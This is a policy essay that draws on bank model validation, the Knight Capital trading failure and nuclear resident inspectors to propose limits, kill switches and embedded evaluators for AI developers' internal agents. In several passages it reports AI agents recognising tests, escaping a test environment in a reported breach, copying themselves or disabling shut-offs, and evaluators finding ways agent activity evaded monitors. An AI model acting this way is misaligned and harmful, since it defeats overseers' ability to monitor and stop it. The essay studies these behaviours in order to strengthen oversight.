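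The trades lost $6.2 billion. In May 2012 JPMorgan returned to the old model and corrected its published value-at-risk figure for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Even the old model would not have predicted a loss of billions, because value at risk estimates losses on an ordinary bad day, not over months in a position too large to sell. But an accurate figure would have kept the limit in force, and someone would have had to shrink the portfolio or openly ask for a higher limit.

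Regulators had some warning, because the bank had sent the OCC reports showing hundreds of breaches of its risk limits. OCC officials told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a "red flag". The Senate investigators criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

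The bank's reasons for changing its model are less clear. Demos, an advocacy group, argues that JPMorgan rushed the new model into use to stop the warnings, and points out that the bank didn't first run it alongside the old one for several months. But according to the bank's review, staff had been working on the model since 2011, partly because they thought the old one exaggerated the risk and partly to meet new Basel rules. Both accounts may be partly right, since people who sincerely think a limit is too strict are also more likely to trust a calculation that relaxes it.

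SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan adopted the model. It warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to error, and recommended testing old and new models against the same outcomes. So a bank can fail to take the right precautions even when guidance describes them, at least when the people who want the new model are powerful and in a hurry.

AI developers have similar opportunities. Most promise in their safety frameworks to add safeguards when a model's test results cross a threshold, so a developer could avoid expensive safeguards by switching to a test that gives lower scores. It could also replace an automatic monitor that flags 400 suspicious actions a day with one that flags 200, then report that its agents were behaving better.

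A rule against this could work without proof of anyone's motive. Whenever a new test or monitor would relax a restriction, the rule could require the developer to run it alongside the old one on the same models and logs, explain any difference in the results to independent validators, and keep the old restriction in force until the validators agreed to the change. This would delay some real improvements, because old tests can be bad too, but the delay could be short, since a computer can run two monitors over the same logs in a few hours.

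### An inventory and independent validators for AI

The inventory is probably the easiest part of bank practice to borrow. It would fill a gap in the New York and Illinois registers, which list companies but not models. An AI developer's inventory could record, for each model and each variant of it:

- which model it came from, and what further training it has had;
- which safeguards staff have removed;
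- who may use it, for what, and with how many agents;
- which systems and networks it can reach;
- who validated it, when, and what weaknesses they found.

The list should include models under development and recently retired ones, as banks' lists do, so that it covers cases like the model OpenAI withdrew from internal use. Staff can create new variants every day, so the developer would need software to keep the list up to date.

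Banks also have to consider the risk from all their models together, which increases when several depend on the same assumptions or data. This matters more for AI, because thousands of agents may be copies of one model. A hundred inventory entries could share one flaw, and assessing each entry alone would miss it.

Independent validation should also transfer well to AI companies, but putting validators in a separate team is not enough. JPMorgan's validators were separate from the investment office and still gave way. Staff at an AI company often own shares in it, so most of them gain if a model goes into use on time. Validators would need pay that doesn't depend on the launch, the power to keep a model out of use, and a way to reach the board or a regulator if managers overrule them. The Illinois audit will not fill this role, because it doesn't judge whether a particular model is fit for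 its work.

Override rates would be easy to collect, because engineers accept or reject a coding model's work all day. A rising rate would be a useful warning, but a low rate would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the code is good or that engineers have stopped reading it. A developer could check whether they are still reading it by secretly adding a few known faults and counting how many the engineers catch.

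### Three million clean runs

Backtesting transfers much less well to AI. A trading model's daily forecast can be checked against the market the next day, which gives a supervisor 250 results a year for an event that should happen two or three times. The AI failures that matter most, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, should hardly ever happen. A developer usually has a record of tests with no such failures and wants to know what that record proves.

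Suppose a model fails in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. The earlier estimate for removing human review from a coding model used the same bound.

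To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run lasts an hour and the developer can do 1,000 at once, this takes 125 days, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. If one run fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total. Even one in a million isn't a very demanding target for agents that work constantly. If 5,000 agents each make one change a day, that rate would produce nearly two serious failures a year.

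As with the Basel test, good models sometimes fail the test and bad ones sometimes pass. A model that fails once in ten million runs is ten times safer than the target, but it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs. If the developer can do only 10,000 runs, a model that fails once in 10,000, a hundred times the target rate, will show no failures 37% of the time.

The bound also requires the test runs to be a fair sample of real use. A market doesn't behave differently because a bank is testing its model, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those. Only 300,000 of three million clean runs are then informative, so the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about how it behaves in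 real use. The developer usually doesn't know how often the model recognises tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as it apparently did in the Hugging Face breach, where the agents tried to work out how their test was scored.

It is also doubtful that the runs are independent. Many may use similar tasks in the same artificial environment, so a million of them could fail to reveal a flaw that appears only with one unusual instruction. In real use, thousands of identical agents could receive that instruction on the same day.

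The profit and loss attribution test suggests a partial remedy. A developer could compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work, for example how often it asks for extra permissions or tries a blocked address. If the rates differed greatly, validators would know that the tests were a poor guide to real use, even if they couldn't say why.

Basel's milder 97.5% limit is similarly useful because less extreme losses happen often enough to count. An AI developer could forecast how many times per 10,000 tasks its agents would try to exceed their permissions, and a regulator could compare the forecast with the logs. Too many attempts would automatically reduce the agents' access until the developer had explained them. This backtest would have enough events to reveal a bad forecast within weeks. But nobody knows how closely blocked attempts are related to disasters, and a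 model that was good at avoiding detection might have very few attempts blocked.

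## Limiting and stopping a system while it runs: automated trading

Trading software is harder to supervise than a bank's models, which validators can spend weeks checking before anyone relies on them. It may send thousands of orders a second to a stock exchange, too many for anyone to read first. If the software goes wrong, the firm that runs it loses money and other investors may trade at distorted prices. American and European regulators therefore require trading firms to put automatic limits around their software, and the European Union also requires firms to be able to stop it immediately. These rules cover software that a firm writes and runs for itself, so they are a good guide to controlling AI agents that developers use internally.

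### Checking orders before they reach the market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without checking the orders.

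The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the rule's text. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with an implausible price or size, alone or together with others sent over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates;
- orders for securities that the person may not trade.

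The broker sets the figures for these limits. It must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise them. But the rule doesn't mention the broker's own trading desk, and a broker that trades with its own money could apparently let its traders influence their limits. An AI developer is like that broker, because the agents work for the developer itself.

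At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for this certification.

### The European rules

The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. It requires them to separate trading desks from risk control and to test new algorithms away from the live trading system. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must also limit the number of securities the algorithm can trade, the number and value of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of exchanges it can use. The firm can start with low limits and raise them later, although the regulation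 sets no timetable for this.

While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge and risk staff who don't report to that trader must both watch it in real time. Their monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of repeated trades, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. If the firm's limits block an order, the firm may send it only in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

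The regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that haven't become trades. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader sent each order. The firm also needs a plan for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market and must test its emergency plans every year.

Each year the firm assesses its own algorithms and controls, and checks that its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. Risk staff write a report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it, but nobody outside the firm has to approve it.

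Neither regime has changed much recently. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published non-binding guidance for national supervisors. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, says ESMA treats "hard blocks", which stop an order automatically, as mandatory and strongly recommends adding "soft blocks", which only warn the trader. Firms that use AI should cover it in their yearly self-assessment. Britain has kept its own version of the EU regulation, including the kill function, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. In the United States, a June 2026 proposal would repeal a separate rule that protects the best prices displayed on other exchanges, but would make only conforming changes to the Market Access Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

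### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost control of its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

In late July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme, due to start on 1 August. The router ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven, and nobody checked his work. The eighth server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally relied on a counter to stop it when an order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on, so on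 the eighth server that setting started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router and looked for the fault while the router kept running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

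Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

Several fairly ordinary controls could have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it.

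| When | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician missed one server | A second technician checking the update |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | The error emails began | Sending them to someone with a duty to act, who would have had 89 minutes |
| 9:30 a.m., within seconds | The router sent orders that customers hadn't placed | An automatic comparison of orders entering and leaving the router |
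| 9:30 a.m., probably within seconds | An internal account passed its $2 million limit | Connecting that limit to the router, so that it blocked further orders |
| In the next few minutes | Staff tried to repair the running system | An instruction to disconnect it first |

Knight had set the $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Over 45 minutes, the firm built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The rate was probably lower before staff spread the fault to the other servers, but even at a tenth of the average, the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds.

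The European kill function might not have helped much on its own, because there is little left to cancel when orders quickly become trades. The automatic switch-off after repeated trades fits this accident better, because it would have worked before anyone understood the fault.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first case under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm, so it probably added little to Knight's reasons for being careful.

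The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill. It fixed that problem but didn't review its controls more broadly. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake, though correct wording wouldn't have stopped the router.

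### Hard limits for AI agents

An AI developer could put a similar checkpoint between its agents and everything they can affect. Whenever an agent tried to spend money, change a file or contact another computer, a separate program would check the request against preset limits and block it if it exceeded them.

| | Limit for one agent | Limit for all agents together | What could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
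| Spending | $50 of computing time a day | $20,000 a day | Harm that costs almost nothing |
| Permissions | Changes to one project, with no power to delete backups | 200 changes a day to the company's main code | A harmful change among the 200 |
| Network access | Ten approved addresses | A cap on total outgoing data | Misuse of an approved address |

The limits for all agents together are essential. Most of Knight's orders would have looked normal individually, and the damage came from their number. If 1,200 agents each spent $50 a day, they would spend $60,000 a day without any breaking its own limit.

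The people who run the agents know best what the work requires, so they should help choose these limits, much as ESMA expects trading, risk, compliance and IT staff to set trading limits together. But they also have deadlines, so a separate team, perhaps the independent validators, should have to approve any increase. A soft block would have to warn a person outside the project, because an agent that received the warning could ignore it and continue.

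Trading algorithms don't usually look for a way around their limits, but AI agents sometimes do, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they got out of their test environment. The checkpoint therefore has to run on machines and accounts that the agents can't alter, and the developer should pay people to attack it. An agent that repeatedly tries blocked actions should automatically lose its access until a named employee restores it.

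Such limits work best against harm that depends on quantity or reach, such as runaway spending, mass deletion of files or a connection to an outside company. They are much less useful against a bad piece of work. Before a broker sends an order to buy 10,000 shares at no more than $30 each, a computer can calculate that the order will cost at most $300,000. But the length of a two-line change to a program doesn't show whether the change is harmless or might let an intruder in. A security hole might also go unnoticed until somebody uses it months later, whereas Knight knew within the day that something had gone badly wrong.

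A developer could partly deal with this by matching the limit to its reviewers' capacity. If reviewers can carefully read 200 changes a day, the agents shouldn't be able to add more than that to the main code each day. The company would lose much of the speed it wanted from the agents, and reviewers would still miss some flaws.

### Rehearsing the shut-off

Limits will sometimes fail, so a developer also needs a way to stop its agents. Suppose 1,200 agents each take one action every ten seconds, or 7,200 actions a minute in total. If staff needed 45 minutes to stop them, as Knight's did, the agents would take 324,000 actions in that time.

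The developer should rehearse the shut-off, preferably more than once a year, which is how often European trading firms must test their emergency plans. In a drill, somebody would raise an alarm without warning and time how long the last agent took to stop. Staff would then look for anything the shut-off had missed, such as a copy on a rented computer or a program an agent had scheduled for later. They would also check that essential work could continue with an older model or with people. A company that can't manage without its agents will hesitate to switch them off, and an employee who has never used the switch may worry about wasting a day's work on a false alarm. The developer should therefore give staff written instructions on when to stop the agents, and make clear that diagnosis comes afterwards.

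A drill in which the agents cooperate may create too much confidence in the shut-off. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that researchers have already caught models trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable a shut-off, so some drills should assume that the agents will resist.

Even a perfect shut-off switch is useless until someone realises it is needed. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents until a week after the attack had ended, so faster alerts would have mattered more than a faster switch. An automatic shut-off could respond to an unexpected outside connection in seconds, but only if the monitoring system could detect the connection.

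### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would require some developers to have a shut-off. On 1 August, the House's official record showed only its introduction.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

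After such an incident, the department could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the department to reconsider, which wouldn't suspend the order, and it could go to court. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no means of shutting down a model itself, so the company would have to do it.

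The bill fits internal deployment poorly. It applies to a company that offers outsiders an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A developer that kept all its models to itself would be exempt. A company covered because of a commercial model might also need a shut-off for its internal models, because the definition of the technology depends only on the cost of computing. The department would have to update these definitions every year, so it could perhaps clarify this.

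The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exempts the Hugging Face breach. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so drafting had evidently begun before the disclosure. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) nonetheless reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the breach. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes better objections in the same article. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that companies may settle for the legal minimum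 instead of competing on safety.

He is probably right about speed. Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials, while Knight lost its $460 million in 45 minutes. An order would be more useful against a company that knew about a continuing danger and refused to stop. Knight's compliance reviews also partly support his worry about minimum standards, although nothing suggests that Knight would have built better controls without a rule.

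For accidents that develop quickly, the duty to have a working switch matters more than the power to order its use. Yet the bill doesn't explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and it specifically requires a check on the switch only after an emergency order. The department might not learn that a switch doesn't work until it needs one.

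## Placing inspectors and evaluators inside the company

An official who works at a developer's offices could watch staff test their shut-off switch and learn before an emergency whether it works. Nuclear regulators and some bank regulators already keep officials at the companies they oversee. In 2026 AI companies began to let in outside evaluators, but by agreement and mostly for a few weeks at a time.

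### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They are government employees whose permanent office is at the plant. Each plant has at least two, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

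The operator must provide the office free of charge and give inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, subject to the usual rules on security and radiation. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk around the plant, watch tests, attend meetings and read the operator's internal reports of faults. A resident inspector may serve at the same plant for no more than seven years.

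The NRC grades inspectors' findings by colour. Where it can, it estimates how much each problem increased the plant's core damage frequency, the yearly chance of serious damage to the fuel.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | The operator fixes the problem |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection |
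| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A long inspection of the whole plant, and possibly orders |

Suppose an emergency pump was broken for a month before anyone noticed, and this added 4 in a million to the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC would rate the finding white and send more inspectors. Because the colour largely determines the response, a resident inspector who gets on well with the plant's managers has less room to be lenient.

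An AI regulator couldn't calculate these figures, but it could grade a finding by which barriers failed. If an agent escaped monitoring, the finding might be green if the agent was inside a sealed network and red if it had access to the internet.

### Teams for the largest banks

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. Each team worked on only one company. Such teams spend most of their time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet its staff, from directors to specialists, and examine a few subjects in depth each year.

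Bank examiners mainly check whether a bank manages its risks well, and leave the management to the bank. When they find a problem, they can tell the bank to fix it by issuing a "matter requiring attention". If the bank doesn't fix it, the regulator can move on to formal orders and fines.

Supervisors don't have to work inside the bank to do this. Charnock and colleagues report that the OCC keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices. An AI regulator could also read many logs remotely. But Charnock and colleagues argue that the most sensitive work is safer on site, because evaluators can use the company's own devices and nobody has to send login details over the internet.

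Both American agencies have been shrinking. The Federal Reserve announced in 2025 that it would cut the supervision division at its Washington headquarters from nearly 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. Roughly 200 people left the NRC in the first eight months of 2025. Neither figure measures the loss of on-site inspectors, because most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for its regional banks and the NRC's losses were spread across the agency.

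### Why few industries have this

Government supervision combines two powers, as Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Officials can get private information without first suspecting an offence, and they can use their judgement about what to do with it. They might give informal advice, require a change or delay a product.

Wills would start with a law that bans certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. Developers would submit regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more, sit in on meetings and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. He points out that supervisors would learn about models the company uses but hasn't announced, information that regulators now lack.

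Most industries get by with occasional inspections. Dedicated teams make sense only under fairly unusual conditions, and there are five good reasons why nuclear power and large banks have them:

- **Gaming.** A company can learn to satisfy a fixed set of reports without becoming any safer. It is harder to prepare for an official who may ask for anything.
- **Complexity.** It can take years to understand one large bank or reactor.
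- **Speed.** A company's condition can get much worse between two annual inspections.
- **High stakes.** The teams are expensive, so they are worthwhile only if an accident could do great harm.
- **Few companies.** The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and only a handful of very large banks.

Frontier AI meets all five conditions at least as well as banking does. Perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier. Placing a team of 20 in each of five companies would take 100 people. At $500,000 a person, including overheads, this would cost $10 million per company, or 2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer under the state laws.

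An industry can have permanent inspectors without being like nuclear power. As Charnock and colleagues note, American law also requires a federal inspector to be present whenever a plant slaughters animals for meat, although slaughterhouses are numerous and fairly simple. The inspector has to be there to examine the animals. The five conditions are therefore more useful as an argument about cost than as a test of whether inspection would work.

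Hiring inspectors may be harder than paying for them. Wills acknowledges that AI companies can offer much higher salaries than governments, and hopes that some experts will accept less in return for real authority. He also warns that officials could treat companies arbitrarily, expand into subjects other agencies already cover, or become a target for hackers who want the companies' secrets. He thinks careful design can deal with all of these problems, but the record of existing inspectors suggests that this will be difficult.

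### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water.

Resident inspectors worked at the plant throughout, and there were signs of the leak for years. By 2001, rust particles were clogging the filters of radiation monitors so badly that staff changed them about every other day. The inspectors knew about some of these signs but didn't connect them with damage to the lid, which they could see only when the reactor was shut down. The operator had also given the NRC false information about its own checks.

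Senior NRC staff then made the problem worse. In late 2001, worried about cracks at plants of this type, they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of December, but they let it run until mid-February after the operator objected. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to reduce the cost to the operator had largely driven this decision.

An inspector at an AI company could make the same mistake with many small warnings. If agents try a blocked address 400 times a day, staff may start to see the attempts as normal and adjust the alarm. The inspector needs enough technical knowledge to ask what is causing the attempts, and enough time to follow up on the answer.

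### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors saw the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had grown very quickly, held long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and relied on large deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. In 2021 the Federal Reserve's supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed its need for cash. In 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but they hadn't finished it when the bank failed in March 2023.

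By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to take out another $100 billion the next day. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough, and that an earlier policy change had made them collect more evidence before they acted.

When its model showed too much risk from higher interest rates, the bank had changed the model's assumptions and kept the bonds. Changing the model to show less risk was also a tactic in the London Whale affair.

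Supervisors had the information for more than a year but did not force this bank to act on it, so more access would not have saved the bank. An AI supervisor could avoid some of this delay by attaching a deadline and an automatic penalty to each serious finding. For example, if a developer didn't fix a gap in its monitoring within two weeks, its agents would lose internet access until it did. The developer could appeal, but its agents would not regain access during the appeal.

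### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying their designs. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could act on the agency's behalf, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the nose down if one sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing more than quadrupled how far the software could move the tail each time it operated. Important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

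In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with powers delegated by the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who hold these powers and barred managers from interfering with their work. The FAA still delegates, and in September 2025 it again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, after several years of issuing them all itself.

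Like the FAA, an AI regulator would be tempted to delegate because the company has most of the experts. It might also use AI to read logs that are too long for people. If the developer supplied that AI, the regulator would be relying on a model closely related to the one it was checking.

### Keeping inspectors independent

Inspectors and evaluators who work inside a company for years can start to share its point of view, which researchers call capture. Sometimes the cause is money, such as the hope of a well-paid job at the company, but often it is just daily contact with clever, friendly people who seem to know what they are doing. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its bank supervision. He found that supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within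 three weeks of starting the job.

Regulators have tried several remedies, and all have costs.

**Rotation** brings in people who haven't got used to a company's habits, but it also removes people just as they have learned how the company works. This would be a greater problem in AI, because few organisations can do the work. Charnock et al. suggest a less demanding substitute, in which colleagues based outside the company review the findings of those placed inside it.

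**Cooling-off periods** stop inspectors from going straight to work for a company they inspected. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can accept pay from a bank they supervised. In AI, such a rule could also stop evaluators from going straight to the developer's competitors, which would protect the developer's secrets. Evaluators under this restriction might pose less of a risk than the developer's own researchers, who can often move straight to a rival.

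**Outside review** means having someone else look for the regulator's mistakes. The NRC's inspector general did this effectively in the Davis-Besse case, but only after the reactor was shut down. Bank regulators also examine the same subject at several banks at once, so that each team of examiners can see whether the bank it supervises is unusually weak. An AI regulator could run the same test of agent monitoring at every developer in the same month.

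Under **a levy**, the industry pays for inspection, but a company can't choose its inspector. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is funded by fees from banks. This works only if companies can't switch regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also depended on fees and was reputed to be more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the thrift office.

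### Evaluators enter the AI companies

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models over the internet. In March a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal agents. The employee found that changing one software setting made an agent's activity look like another kind of traffic, most of which Anthropic didn't monitor. METR thought an outsider who didn't know Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to find this. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it.

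One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did similar work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The researchers could not say on their own authority what OpenAI had removed from the public version.

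These results are the best evidence that embedded evaluators are useful. Both companies presumably wanted their monitoring to work, but an outsider found weaknesses in it within weeks.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much a short visit can miss. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that three researchers originally had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. The agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, but three people working eight hours a day have only 144 hours in six days. The researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They also couldn't question the model involved.

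### Promises and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would host outside evaluators permanently, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

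Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It doesn't specify what an auditor may see, so a company could meet this pledge with a fairly superficial review.

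The companies were more cautious in private. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports when working with new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

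Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule seems sensible, because even an honest evaluator will find it hard to criticise a client that also brings in much larger contracts for other work.

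### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who, according to Mowshowitz, were safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He feared this would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety. OpenAI disputed his account and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained central to its safety work.

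The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from passing on secrets, even to people it has invited in. But both explanations could be true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, other employees may now say less to evaluators.

Employees who speak to an outsider have clearer legal protection when the outsider is a government official. American nuclear rules forbid operators from punishing employees for telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about a possible violation. A private evaluator's contract can include a similar protection, but it binds only the company that signs it, and employees who aren't parties to it may find it hard to enforce.

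### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with its four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their developer.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
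- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training and fix faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so this is closer to technical help than to an inspection.

In an earlier GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues divide the problem of how such arrangements should work into seven questions and recommend an answer to each. The table compares their answers with OpenAI's agreements.

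| Question | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI's first agreements |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security, and alignment | Mainly alignment and some monitoring |
| How do they get information? | The same access as staff who do similar work, including internal messages | Selected models and records, and approved staff |
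| How long do they stay? | Permanently | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they look? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes | During the agreed period |
| What terms apply? | Written terms on access, security, independence and legal protection | Written protocols that include conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
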